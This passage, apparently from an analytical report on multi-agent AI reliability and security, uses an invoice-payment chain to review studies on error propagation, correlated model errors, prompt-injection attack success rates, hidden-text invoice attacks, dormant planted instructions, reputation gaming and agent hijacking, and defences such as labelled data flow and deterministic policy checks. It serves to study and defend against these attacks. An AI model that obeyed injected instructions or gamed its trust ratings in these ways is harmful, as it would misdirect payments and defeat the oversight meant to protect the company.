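In the main runs, GPT-5.3 almost certainly always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third. GPT-5.3's average hallucination score, 0.417564, is also the average for all first agents. Llama's, 0.272413, is also the average for the last agents in the three-agent chains, and DeepSeek-V3's figures fit the second position. This is a problem for the main comparison because the scores may have fallen either because later agents corrected earlier ones or because the models in the later positions produce lower-scoring answers anyway.

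A further test, in which the researchers put the three models in every possible order, helps to separate these explanations:

| Order of models | Final hallucination score | Final factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 | 0.263 | 0.772 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.3, Llama 3 | 0.271 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.3, Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.304 | 0.781 |
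| Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.3 | 0.326 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3, GPT-5.3 | 0.338 | 0.791 |

GPT-5.3's hallucination score was about 0.42 when it went first and about 0.33 when it went last, so reading earlier answers seems to have helped. DeepSeek-V3 scored about 0.35 in second place and about 0.30 in third, which suggests a longer chain also helps. But replacing GPT-5.3 with Llama in the last position lowered the score by about another 0.065, so the choice of final model accounts for a large part of the headline result. The orders with the lowest hallucination scores also had the lowest accuracy, so it isn't obvious which order is best.

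These results are evidence against independence, since the quality of an agent's answer depended on what it had read. They also suggest that repair can be more common than amplification. But each agent in this study rewrote the same answer, and the models probably already had a good deal of information about photosynthesis. The matcher has no such information about what a supplier charged. When Singh and Pawar planted false numbers in pipelines without checks at the handoffs, the numbers survived. The design of *Hallucination Cascade* also included planted errors and chains of five and seven agents, but the paper gives no separate results for them. The study didn't account for prompt injection either, as the researchers acknowledge.

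### The claim that agents amplify errors 17.2 times

A Google study seems to give a much more pessimistic answer. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a summary for a general audience, reports that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and that a central coordinator reduced this to 4.4 times. If the company applied the first figure to its reader's 2% failure rate, it would expect about a third of invoices to go wrong.

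The original paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), contains both figures. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in five arrangements, a single agent and four types of team. They ran each on four benchmarks, covering web research, financial analysis, office work and planning in the game Minecraft, for 180 configurations in all. Every arrangement had the same limit on total tokens, the units of text that a model processes, so each agent in a team had fewer to use than an agent working alone.

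"Independent" here means that the agents worked in parallel without communicating, and a final step combined their results. They weren't a chain, and the researchers didn't select them for having statistically independent errors. In the centralized arrangement, a coordinator gave work to the other agents and reviewed their results.

The first version of the paper defines error amplification as a team's error rate divided by a single agent's, and calls it a "relative failure probability". It can't be the ratio of failed tasks. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks on average and failed on 53.4%, and 17.2 times 53.4% is more than 900%. The paper's own success rates give much smaller ratios:

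| Arrangement | Success rate | Failure rate compared with a single agent | Error amplification given in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized (agents debate) | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid (coordinator and debate) | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

A later version, which covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks, keeps the values 17.2 and 4.4 but corrects their description. It describes them as trace-level figures, meaning that they come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' logs, and defines a separate measure for failed tasks. Each arrangement has one value, which the researchers apply to every benchmark.

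*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if *n* agents have the same independent chance of error, and any surviving error ruins the result, then the team fails at most *n* times as often as one agent. The limit holds even without independence, because the chance that at least one agent errs is no more than the sum of their individual chances. Most of Google's teams had three or four agents, and the largest had nine, so under these conditions they could not have failed 17.2 times as often as one agent. The paper nevertheless cites Google's figures alongside its theorem.

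Even if 17.2 only measures errors in the logs, it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 16.8% of cases for independent teams and 12.3% to 18.7% for single agents. The rates for numerical errors and omitted context were also within the single-agent range. They also put the amplification for independent teams at just 4.6%, and report that teams with some form of cross-checking made 22.7% fewer errors than single agents. In the first version of the paper, amplification did significantly more harm on tasks with many tools, but that effect is no longer statistically significant in the later version.

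Kim and Liu's summary adds to the confusion by describing amplification as how often one agent's mistake reaches the final result, a rate that can't exceed 100%.

The success rates are more useful than the amplification figures. In financial analysis, where agents could study revenue and costs separately, a coordinated team raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. In the Minecraft tasks, where each step depends on the one before, a single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time and every kind of team did worse, at 17.0% to 34.6%. Much of that loss may come from splitting the token budget and passing shortened messages, so it doesn't measure how errors spread. But it suggests that a company should compare its chain with a single agent doing the whole job.

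### Different models make the same mistakes

Even if the company uses a different model for each agent, their failures may not be independent. Software engineers had hoped for independent failures from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system compares the results. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which the versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), the causes included similar habits of design and reasoning, and ambiguous specifications that different programmers misread in the same way. Several models could likewise misread an ambiguous invoice, such as one that shows two totals.

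Plenty of evidence shows that language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard called Helm. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

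Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, as did models with the same basic architecture. But more accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Buying the best model from each of four vendors may therefore provide less variety than it seems to.

However, agreement on a wrong answer is not quite the right measure for a chain. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes joint failure, the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is, from error agreement, the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The leaderboard comparison measured error agreement.

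Suppose the reader and the matcher fail together on 10 invoices in 1,000, and at least one of them fails on 60. Their joint failure is 10 of those 60, or 17%, whereas it would be about 1.4% if they failed independently. Both succeed on 94% of invoices, compared with 93.1% under independence, and this rate is the same whether they make the same error or different ones. Error agreement matters when one agent checks another, because a checker that arrives at the same wrong account number will approve it. Similarly, when Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader marked shared errors as correct and so overrated models less accurate than itself.

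Joint failure can also be more common than comparisons of two models suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) looked at 330 competition mathematics problems that 67 leading models had all attempted. Every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. If failures were independent, this would almost never happen, even if each model failed half of all problems. A statistical model based on how often each pair failed together predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is a rough estimate because it rests on 17 cases (95% range 3.0% to 8.1%), and a wrong answer key would make every model appear to fail. Still, the company shouldn't estimate how often all its agents will fail together from how often each pair does.

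In all these comparisons, different models answered the same question, while the agents in the invoice chain do different jobs. Their failures are most likely to coincide where the jobs overlap, for example if the checker looks again at the blurred scan that the reader misread. The payer mostly fills in a bank form, so its errors may be largely unrelated to those of the other agents. It is therefore risky to assume that a correlation measured on a leaderboard also holds in a chain.

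The company can measure the overlap in its own records. If the reader and the matcher fail independently, both should fail on about one invoice in 1,000. Five or more such invoices in 1,000 would be unlikely to occur by chance, with a probability below 1 in 200. The company must count only the matcher's own failures, because a matcher that receives the wrong amount may fail for that reason alone. It can check by giving the matcher the correct reading of the same invoice and seeing whether the matcher still picks the wrong order.

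## Can the risk of attack be expressed as a failure rate?

The company can estimate how often its reader misreads an amount by checking a sample of ordinary invoices, because honest suppliers don't design their invoices to fool the reader. A fraudster does, so the estimate may not hold for fraudulent invoices.

Suppose that, in ordinary use, one invoice in 10,000 has a layout that makes the reader take the account number from the wrong line. A test of 1,000 invoices will probably miss this fault. A fraudster who discovers the layout can use it on every invoice, and the reader will then fail every time. Ordinary errors are as likely on a $40 invoice as on a $400,000 one, but the fraudster will save the layout for a large invoice. An agent's reliability depends on the mix of invoices it receives, which an attacker can choose.

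*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) shows how much attackers gain by reusing attacks that work. In a public competition, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. With a selected set of attacks, however, the success rate against most models came close to 100% within ten tries. The models are old now, but any attacker can still select attacks that work and repeat them.

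### Effort in place of time

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) made the best case for measuring security anyway. The official security ratings of the time described the safeguards built into a system, and nobody could infer from a higher rating that a system would suffer fewer breaches. The researchers wanted figures for actual breaches, like those that engineers have for failures.

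Their main difficulty was time. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, which tells its owner nothing about how well it would resist an attack. They therefore replaced time with the attacker's effort, which includes money, hours, skill and any practice on a similar system elsewhere. Effort also covers attacks that take almost no time, such as a bribe. If E is the effort that attackers spend before the next breach, the security function is:

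R(e) = P(E > e)

The probability that the system is still secure after attackers have spent effort e corresponds to the reliability function R(t). Mean effort to breach corresponds to mean time to failure. For example, if the breach rate is constant and the mean effort is $5,000, an attacker with a budget of $500 has about a 10% chance of success, and one with $5,000 has a 63% chance.

To predict breaches per year, the company would also need to know how much effort attackers will spend in a year. Littlewood and colleagues left that out because it depends more on the system's surroundings than on the system itself. A chain that pays for stationery and one that pays for machinery could be equally hard to breach but attract very different attackers.

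They also doubted that the breach rate would be constant. If an attacker tries the most promising ideas first, the rate falls as those ideas run out, but it rises as the attacker learns from failed attempts. These effects might cancel out. An owner who faces many small attackers one after another might also see a roughly constant rate, even if each attacker's rate varies. But attackers invent new methods and abandon old ones, so the mix of inputs never settles as it can in ordinary use. Some systems may also withstand any amount of effort, in which case a mean effort to breach doesn't exist.

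Owners rarely have the data this measure needs. They would have to record the effort behind failed attacks as well as successful ones, and they may not notice every breach. Once an attacker has found a weakness, further breaches through it take very little effort, so the researchers count only the first. They recommend starting with systems of modest security, where breaches are common enough to study, and having cooperative attackers target them in controlled experiments.

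Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) analysed data from such experiments in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*. They suggested that attackers first learn about the system, then try standard attacks, and then invent new ones. In the standard attack phase, the times between breaches were exponentially distributed, as they would be with a constant failure rate, so reliability methods might apply there. The result doesn't cover newly invented attacks, which an owner has the least chance of preparing for.

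*Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory, 2005) estimates how long an attacker would need to compromise a component, based on the attacker's skill and the component's known vulnerabilities. This method suits software with published flaws better than language models, because nobody can list all the sentences that might mislead a model. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed work from 1981 to 2008 and found it unclear whether most methods for quantifying security were valid.

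### Counting attempts

With AI agents, researchers can at least count attempted attacks, which take little effort and are easy to log. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and also conceal it. About one in 31 attempts succeeded, 8,648 in total. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model, or about one in 200 attempts, to 8.5% for the least resistant, or about one in 12. Attacks that beat the most resistant models also worked 44% to 81% of the time when the researchers tried them on other models, so effort spent on one agent can make the next one easier to attack.

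In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier version of Fable 5.2, Anthropic reports two further tests based on attempts. The first used 1,804 fixed attacks from public competitions. The second used an automated attacker that the security company Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. The attacker then made 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios. The table gives results without the prompt injection detectors that Anthropic uses in many of its products.

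| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 1 attempt | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Trained attacker: successful attempts | Trained attacker: scenarios breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 looks safer than Opus 5 in the first test but less safe in the second. This may be partly because the fixed attacks also covered other kinds of work. But even in coding alone, 0.3% of the fixed attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts, far below the trained attacker's 9.26% per attempt. A company that based its trust value for Fable 5.1 on the first test would greatly underestimate the risk from the trained attacker.

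The second test also rules out a single constant breach rate. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had an independent 9.26% chance of success, a scenario would survive 200 attempts only about four times in a billion, but nine of the 40 scenarios did. The successful attacks must have been concentrated in the easier scenarios, so the average of about 11 attempts per breach is too high for those and far too low for the rest.

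A record with no breaches is also hard to interpret. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes a test in which people emailed an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 about 6,000 times to make it leak a secret, and none succeeded. The Wilson lower bound for that record is 0.9994, or at most about one breach in 1,560 attempts. This is good evidence that simple attacks on that assistant seldom work, but the bound applies only to similar attempts, and a skilled attacker with weeks to prepare might do much better.

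Effort also combines differently from failure rates along a chain. Suppose it costs a fraudster an average of $2,000 to fool the reader, $500 to fool the matcher, $8,000 to fool the checker and $3,000 to fool the payer. If fooling any one agent is enough to divert a payment, a fraudster who knows these costs will attack the matcher and spend $500, so the weakest-link rule also applies to the cost of an attack. If the fraudster must fool both the matcher and the checker, the costs add up to $8,500.

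### The AgentFence break rates

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks succeed against eight agent designs. All eight ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so that any differences would come from the software around it: how each agent plans, what it remembers, which tools it can call and how it delegates. The tasks were based on 91 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from more than one document. The researchers turned each question into a longer conversation in which the agent planned its research, found sources, answered, cited evidence and responded to follow-up questions.

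They used 14 classes of attack and introduced the hostile content gradually, without resetting the agent between turns. A run counted as a security break if the log showed at least one of five things. The agent might use a tool without permission, use a permitted tool unsafely, obey someone who lacked authority, let an attacker alter its goals or memory, or give a wrong answer because of the hostile content. Ordinary wrong answers did not count. The mean security break rate is the average over all the attack classes that apply to a design:

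| Agent design, from least to most exposed | Average break rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| LlamaIndex | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Open-Researcher | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Deep-Researcher | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| OpenDevin | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| BabyAGI | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| CrewAI | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| AutoGPT | 0.51 | 0.07 |

LangGraph's 0.29 comes from runs in which researchers used attacks they had written and gave each class equal weight, so it doesn't mean that an attacker will breach 29% of its tasks in ordinary use. Real attackers concentrate on what works, and their success rate depends heavily on which class of attack they pick. Averaged over the eight designs, attacks that make an agent run up costs succeeded 62% of the time and hostile passages planted in documents succeeded 47% of the time, but direct and indirect prompt injection each succeeded less than 20% of the time.

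The rates also depend on the settings. Loosening the limits on the agents raised the rate for attacks through delegation from 18% to 46% and the rate for abuse of code execution from 22% to 49%. In two designs, switching off lasting memory cut breaks from poisoned documents and manipulated plans by up to 35%. Changing the model also changed the rates, although the differences between designs remained. A break rate therefore applies to one combination of design, model, settings, tasks and attacks, and it may go out of date when any of them changes.

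To turn a break rate into an expected number of breaches, the company needs one more figure:

breaches per invoice = share of invoices that carry an attack × break rate for those attacks

If one invoice in 10,000 carries an attack and 29% of attacks succeed, the company should expect one breach in about 34,500 invoices. But when fraudsters learn that an attack works, they will send more of them, whereas blurred scans don't become more common because the reader handles them badly. At one attack per 100 invoices, the same agent would suffer a breach about every 345 invoices.

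The paper's results are also inconsistent. A summary table shows direct prompt injection breaking all eight designs in at least 30% of runs, which can't be true if the average is below 20%. For authorization confusion, in which an agent obeys the wrong party, the same table puts seven designs below 30%. The average could then be at most 39%, even if the eighth design broke in every run, but the paper gives 54%. The ranking of designs may still be right, but choosing one on this evidence alone would be unwise.

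### The argument for deterministic boundaries

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory write that "probabilistic compliance is not compliance". They reject the idea that a low enough attack rate makes an agent secure.

They start from the fact that a model receives instructions and data in one stream. If nothing outside the model records where each piece of text came from, the model can judge text only by its content, which an attacker can imitate. They argue that for every trained filter, some text therefore has a nonzero chance of getting through. Adding a second model as a guard doesn't change this if the guard reads the same stream. So only something outside the model can guarantee that text in an invoice never triggers an action reserved for the user.

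In this design, the model proposes an action from a fixed list. An ordinary program checks the proposal against a written policy and the labels on the data, then allows or refuses it. The part of the system that reads untrusted documents can't carry out sensitive actions, and the part that carries them out receives only labelled summaries or extracted fields.

The argument works well for the invoice with hidden white text about new bank details. Suppose the policy allows payments only to accounts in the supplier records, and only the purchasing manager can change those records. The program then blocks the payment however persuasive the text is and however many times the attacker tries. For this attack, the company doesn't need to know how often the model follows such text.

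The policy doesn't stop a registered supplier from billing the company for machinery that never arrived. The account is in the records and the amount is within the limit, so the policy permits the payment. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that their design prevents forbidden actions but not harm done through permitted ones. The company could require a delivery record before each payment, but then it would have to rely on whoever writes those records. Eventually a person or a model must judge whether an invoice is genuine, and that judgement has an error rate.

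The theoretical result also shows only that the probability is above zero, and it could be as low as one in a trillion. Bhattarai and Vu reply that even a 5% success rate is not reassuring when one success can expose a password. They are right about passwords, but a company might reasonably accept a small risk on $40 payments, as shops accept some shoplifting.

The guarantee also holds only if the policy is correct, every action passes through the checking program, and the program has no bugs. Finding a bug takes effort, so Littlewood and colleagues' question about how much effort a breach takes applies to the checking program too.

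Bhattarai and Vu have not reported tests of the design. They propose targets, including no forbidden actions in injection tests and less than a 10% loss in task success. The second target may be hard to meet, since FIDES, which relies on similar checks, lost far more.

They object to using a reliability figure to decide who may do what, but not to calculating one for ordinary errors. They multiply accuracies along a chain themselves.

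### How an attacker can earn a high trust value

A policy may use trust values, for example by reserving payments above $10,000 for agents rated at least 0.99. This gives attackers a reason to manipulate the values.

Suppose the company hires an outside agent to make payments and rates it by its Wilson lower bound. The agent's owner is a fraudster. The agent makes 1,000 payments of $40, all correct. Each costs the owner 50 cents, or $500 for all of them. The agent passes the 0.99 threshold after 381 payments. The company then gives it a payment of $400,000, and it sends the money to its owner.

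| | After 1,000 honest payments | After the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Success fraction | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Wilson lower bound | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Share of money sent to the right account | 100% | 9% |

After the theft, the agent still qualifies for large payments, and it would lose that status only after a fourth theft. The rules for chains don't help either. Before the theft, replacing the company's own payer, rated 0.97, with this agent, rated 0.996, would have raised the product of the chain's ratings from 0.894 to 0.918 and left the weakest-link score at 0.95.

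The bound's formula assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones, but the fraudster deliberately made it different. Littlewood and colleagues count any effort with malicious intent as part of an attack. By that definition, the 1,000 honest payments were part of the attack, so the breach cost the fraudster $500 and brought in $400,000.

A separate record for large payments would help, because the agent would then need 381 honest large payments to reach 0.99. The company could also limit how much an agent can steal at once. If honest work earns the owner $5,000 a year and each payment is limited to $1,000, the owner would lose more than they gain by stealing, provided that the company notices the first theft quickly and the owner can't return under another name.

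An agent with a bad record can often return easily under a new name. Under the Beta estimate, an agent with two successes and eight failures has a trust value of 0.25, while a newly registered agent starts at 0.5. The owner of the bad agent can therefore double its trust value by registering it again under a new name. Starting newcomers near zero removes this incentive but makes it harder for honest new agents to find work.

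Some rating systems let a bad agent recover its rating without changing its name. Under the decay rule that Jlassi and colleagues use, an agent rated 0.1 would climb to 0.3 after 30 idle days and 0.4 after 60. The rule is a reasonable way to discount an outdated record, but it also lets a dishonest agent improve its rating by waiting.

An attacker can also register many agents and have them vouch for one another, which is called a Sybil attack. The identity checks that Nichols and colleagues recommend stop one agent from impersonating another, but they don't necessarily reveal that 100 agents have the same owner. An attacker would only have to spread the false agents over three lines of business to satisfy MolTrust's rule on endorsements.

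Subjective logic offers better protection at first. The company has no belief in an unknown recommender, so a thousand recommendations from strangers leave it as uncertain as before. But the partner firm earned a belief of 0.80 with just eight good recommendations. False agents could do the same by recommending eight agents that everyone already knows to be good, and then recommend the attacker's.

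False ratings can lower a trust value as well as raise it. Under the weakest-link rule, an attacker who only wants to cause disruption needs to discredit just one agent. For example, ten false complaints against the newly installed payer that got 29 of 30 invoices right would reduce its success fraction from 0.967 to 0.725. The whole chain's trust value would drop to 0.725, and a company that requires 0.9 would stop paying its suppliers.

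The company could accept ratings only from parties to a real transaction, which makes false ratings more expensive. But an attacker can still get good ratings by trading with accomplices, or make bad ratings true by sending the payer deliberately confusing requests.

The quickest way for an attacker to get a good reputation may be to hijack an agent that already has one. If an attacker uses prompt injection to take control of an agent that has made 1,000 honest payments, the attacker gets the agent's score of 0.996 without making any honest payments, and keeps it until somebody discovers the hijacking.

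## How can trust rise again partway along a chain?

Under both rules, trust in a result can only stay level or fall along the chain. An emailed invoice labeled 0.2 is still labeled 0.2 when it reaches the payer, even if a clerk has phoned the supplier and confirmed every line. If the company multiplies instead and adds a second checker rated 0.99, the chain's calculated reliability drops from 0.894 to 0.885, although the new checker may well catch errors the other agents missed.

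A company that gets its invoices from outside can't work for long if trust never rises again along a chain. How it should restore trust depends on what its trust values mean. A label records where data came from, so it should rise only when a better source vouches for the data. A success probability should rise when some step in the chain removes errors.

### Raising a label

Endorsement is a controlled step that raises the trust label of a piece of data after a check. It is hard to decide who may take that step. If the agent that read an email could endorse its contents, an attacker could get them endorsed by writing in the email that the finance department had verified the account. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, applies the principle from earlier work on information flow that only a party that is itself trusted on the data may raise their label,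 and that untrusted data can never be used to justify raising their own label.

Louck's system, TMA-NM, protects the memory an agent keeps between sessions. Like Shkolnikov's system, it labels each item by the channel it arrived on and applies the weakest-link rule. An attacker therefore gains nothing when the agent rewrites an email in its own words, or when a trusted tool returns text that the attacker fed into it. Planting the same claim in several places doesn't help either. The agent can use an untrusted value in a payment only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it, or if the user authorizes that exact payment. The authorization covers one tool, one value and one amount, and can be used only once.

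For the emailed invoice, the two sources could be the company's supplier records and a bank's account-confirmation service. Ten more emails with the same account number would add nothing. Two services from the same vendor would count as one source, because TMA-NM requires separate identities, separate administration and no shared data.

In Louck's tests on eight models, endorsement made agents more useful but no more secure. With the whole system running, agents completed 96% of tasks, the same share as with no defence, and none of the 4,032 attacked runs ended in a harmful action. When Louck switched endorsement off, the attacks still failed, but task completion fell to 77% because agents could no longer act on genuine information from outside.

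Louck also gave an attacker control of some trusted sources. The attack never succeeded with one corrupt source, but it succeeded in 67% of runs with two independent ones. Requiring a third confirmation stopped it. Two corrupt sources with a shared provider also succeeded in 67% of runs when the monitor only counted confirmations, but never when it took the shared provider into account. The protection therefore depends on how well the company knows which sources depend on each other. It also requires inputs to be labelled correctly when they enter the chain, and Louck leaves open how often two independent sources exist for a routine payment. Where they don't, the user has to confirm.

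*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) relies on confirmation throughout. The model that plans the work never reads untrusted memory. A second model, which has no tools, searches the memory, and the planning model gets a handle, a reference it can pass to a tool but can't open. Before an untrusted value reaches a sensitive tool, a gate shows the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and a person or another model accepts or rejects the value.

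The researchers use a proof-checking program to prove two properties. First, every value that reaches a sensitive tool was typed by the user or confirmed by someone, character for character, for that tool. Second, hidden text can't change the agent's behaviour unless it also changes something on the gate's display. An attacker can therefore influence a payment only in view of whoever operates the gate.

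Neither property makes a confirmed value correct. A confirmation also covers more than a user might expect, because it applies to a value and a tool, not to a particular payment. If the company has confirmed one supplier's account number for a $40 invoice and the amount $400,000 for a machine from another supplier, the agent may combine the two without asking again. TMA-NM's single-use authorizations would prevent this but would require more requests.

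Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an email plants an instruction that lies dormant until a later session. No attack succeeded when a language model acted as the gate. But this is limited evidence that the gate works, because even a gate that accepted everything let through only 0% to 10% of attacks, depending on the agent's model. In many cases, the model that searched the memory may have passed on nothing harmful. The evidence that the gate hinders legitimate work is clearer. Language models wrongly rejected between 3% and 34% of legitimate requests. With Kimi K2.5 as the agent, the average score on useful tasks fell from 91% with a perfect gate to 71% with a small model as the gate.

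Users can also share their endorsements. Once enough of them have confirmed the same item for the same tool, later users may skip the confirmation. In a simulated community of 120 users, this cut approvals by 38%. The risk of endorsing a poisoned item rose in the simulations when reviewers tended to make the same mistakes. In a live test with up to 90 agents, the community endorsed none of 12 planted instructions. But all the agents in each run came from one model family, so a better-disguised instruction that fooled one reviewer might have fooled most of them.

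### Keeping a label from falling

Sometimes a label drops when it shouldn't, and preventing that drop removes the need to raise the label later. This label creep often starts with an input that contributes nothing to the result, such as a stranger's email that the reader opens alongside an invoice.

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) propagates labels only from the inputs that influenced an output. The model first answers from everything it has retrieved. The system then calculates how likely the model would be to give the same answer without the least trusted documents. If the answer is still almost as likely, the model writes a new one from the more trusted documents alone, which gets their higher label.

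The method is safe because the model writes the answer again without the untrusted text in its input. A wrong estimate of influence may make the answer worse, but it can't let untrusted text into the result. This guarantee depends on the documents having been labelled correctly.

In a test with 40 short conversations between a user and an agent, the label could rise in 20. The method raised it in 17 of those 20 with a small Llama 2 model and in 19 with a large one. Of the labels that could rise on questions about news articles, it raised 57% with the small model but only 39% with the large one. The models are old, and the method needs extra model calls for each answer. An attacker can also add distracting text that keeps the label from rising, which takes no money from the company but may stop a legitimate payment.

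If the company knows in advance that the bank tool requires 0.9, it can skip the search and give the agent only documents rated 0.9 or higher. Neither approach helps with an emailed invoice, where the amount appears only in the untrusted text.

*Trident* (2026) handles that case by sealing untrusted values. A planning model chooses the actions but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads the text but has no permissions, and a third writes the security rules from trusted inputs alone. An ordinary program checks everything the three produce. The planner may ask the second model only questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among *k* options counts as log₂ *k* bits. The administrator limits these answers to a total of β bits, and limits feedback, such as whether a tool call succeeded, to σ bits. If the trusted inputs, the user's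 decisions and all random choices stay the same, an attacker can select among at most 2^(β+σ) sequences of visible actions.

The paper's example is a caterer's invoice that a manager forwards by email. The planner asks whether the email contains an invoice (1 bit) and which of three vendors on file sent it (about 1.58 bits). It receives only a handle to the amount, which it can put into a payment without reading the amount itself. The payment rule accepts an untrusted amount up to $5,000 but takes the account number only from the company's vendor records. An email with new bank details therefore can't redirect the money, though it can inflate the bill up to the limit.

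No label rises in this design. The amount stays untrusted, but it doesn't lower trust in the planner's later decisions, and the rule sets which parts of a payment may be untrusted. This suits invoices well because some fields are much more dangerous than others.

The researchers tested Trident on 45 tasks, and in nearly all of them part of the plan depended on the content of an untrusted document. Under attack, Trident completed 54% to 74% of the tasks, depending on the model, while FIDES without user approvals completed about 5% or fewer. When both systems could ask a user for approval, FIDES completed more tasks than Trident with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (75% against 64%) but fewer with GPT-4.1 (37% against 54%). Between 3% and 5% of attacks on Trident succeeded if the user approved every request, and none succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. Real users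 would fall somewhere between these two cases. Trident asked for approval about once per task.

These results came from sealing, the payment rules and the user. The bit budgets had no effect because the researchers set them too high to stop anything. A typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers, and 19 bits already allow more than 500,000 sequences of actions. The proof is sound but guarantees little about safety at that scale, and even a single bit can do harm if the rules permit a harmful choice. The proofs also assume that every action passes through the checking program and that each tool correctly declares which data it reads and changes.

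In one test, a coordinator agent passed tasks to specialist agents, and all of them shared one checking program and one pair of budgets. Without Trident, injected text reached the coordinator in 17 of 90 attacked runs. With Trident, there was one apparent case, but the matching text was dates from the user's own request. The test was run once with one style of attack, but it suggests that sealed values can pass from agent to agent without spreading an injection.

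### Checks and retries

A success probability can't rise on anyone's authority. It rises only if fewer errors get through. Suppose a check inspects each of the matcher's outputs, catches a share *v* of the bad ones and never rejects a good one. After each rejection, the matcher tries again with the same chance of success, *p*, as before. On any attempt, a good output passes with probability *p* and a bad one slips through with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*). Everything else goes back. The share of good outputs among those that pass is therefore:

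success after checking = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − v))

With *p* = 0.95 and *v* = 0.8, trust in the matcher rises to 0.95/0.96, or about 0.990. Trust in the invoice chain rises from 0.894 to about 0.931, so 69 in 1,000 invoices fail instead of 106. The weakest-link value rises from 0.95 to 0.97, because the payer is now the weakest agent.

If every agent had a check this good, the chain would reach 0.978. With only one check, on the finished payment order just before the money leaves, it would reach 0.977. However, each rejection would then send the invoice through the whole chain again, and an error that later agents have explained away may be harder to spot at the end.

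The company can't infer *v* from the checker's success rate. A checker that approved everything would be right on 95% of the matcher's outputs, but its *v* would be zero. The 0.99 in the invoice chain is the share of invoices that the checker handles correctly, and most of those contain no error. A checker that makes the same mistakes as the matcher will also have a low *v*.

False alarms do less damage to reliability than one might expect. If the check also rejects a share *f* of good outputs, the formula becomes:

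success after checking = p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − v))

At *f* = 0.2, well within the range that Jiang and colleagues measured, the matcher still reaches 0.987. But the workload grows, because the check now sends back 23% of outputs instead of 4%. If a person handles each rejection, that is 230 interruptions per 1,000 invoices.

The formula also allows unlimited retries, but most of the benefit comes from the first. With a single retry, 988 of 1,000 invoices come out right, 10 or 11 come out wrong, and one or two fail the check twice and go to a clerk.

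All of these figures depend on each retry having the same chance of success as the first attempt. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, gives a reason to doubt this. A failed attempt usually stays in the agent's context, where the agent may repeat its own mistake. Yang calls this context contamination and models it with two success rates, p₀ for the first attempt and a lower p₁ for every later one. The chance of success within *K* attempts is then:

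p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)^(K−1)]

Yang applied the formula to published results for Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of a set of real software problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, three would have solved 98.6%. The formula matches the actual result when p₁ is 0.113, which means a retry would succeed only about one time in nine.

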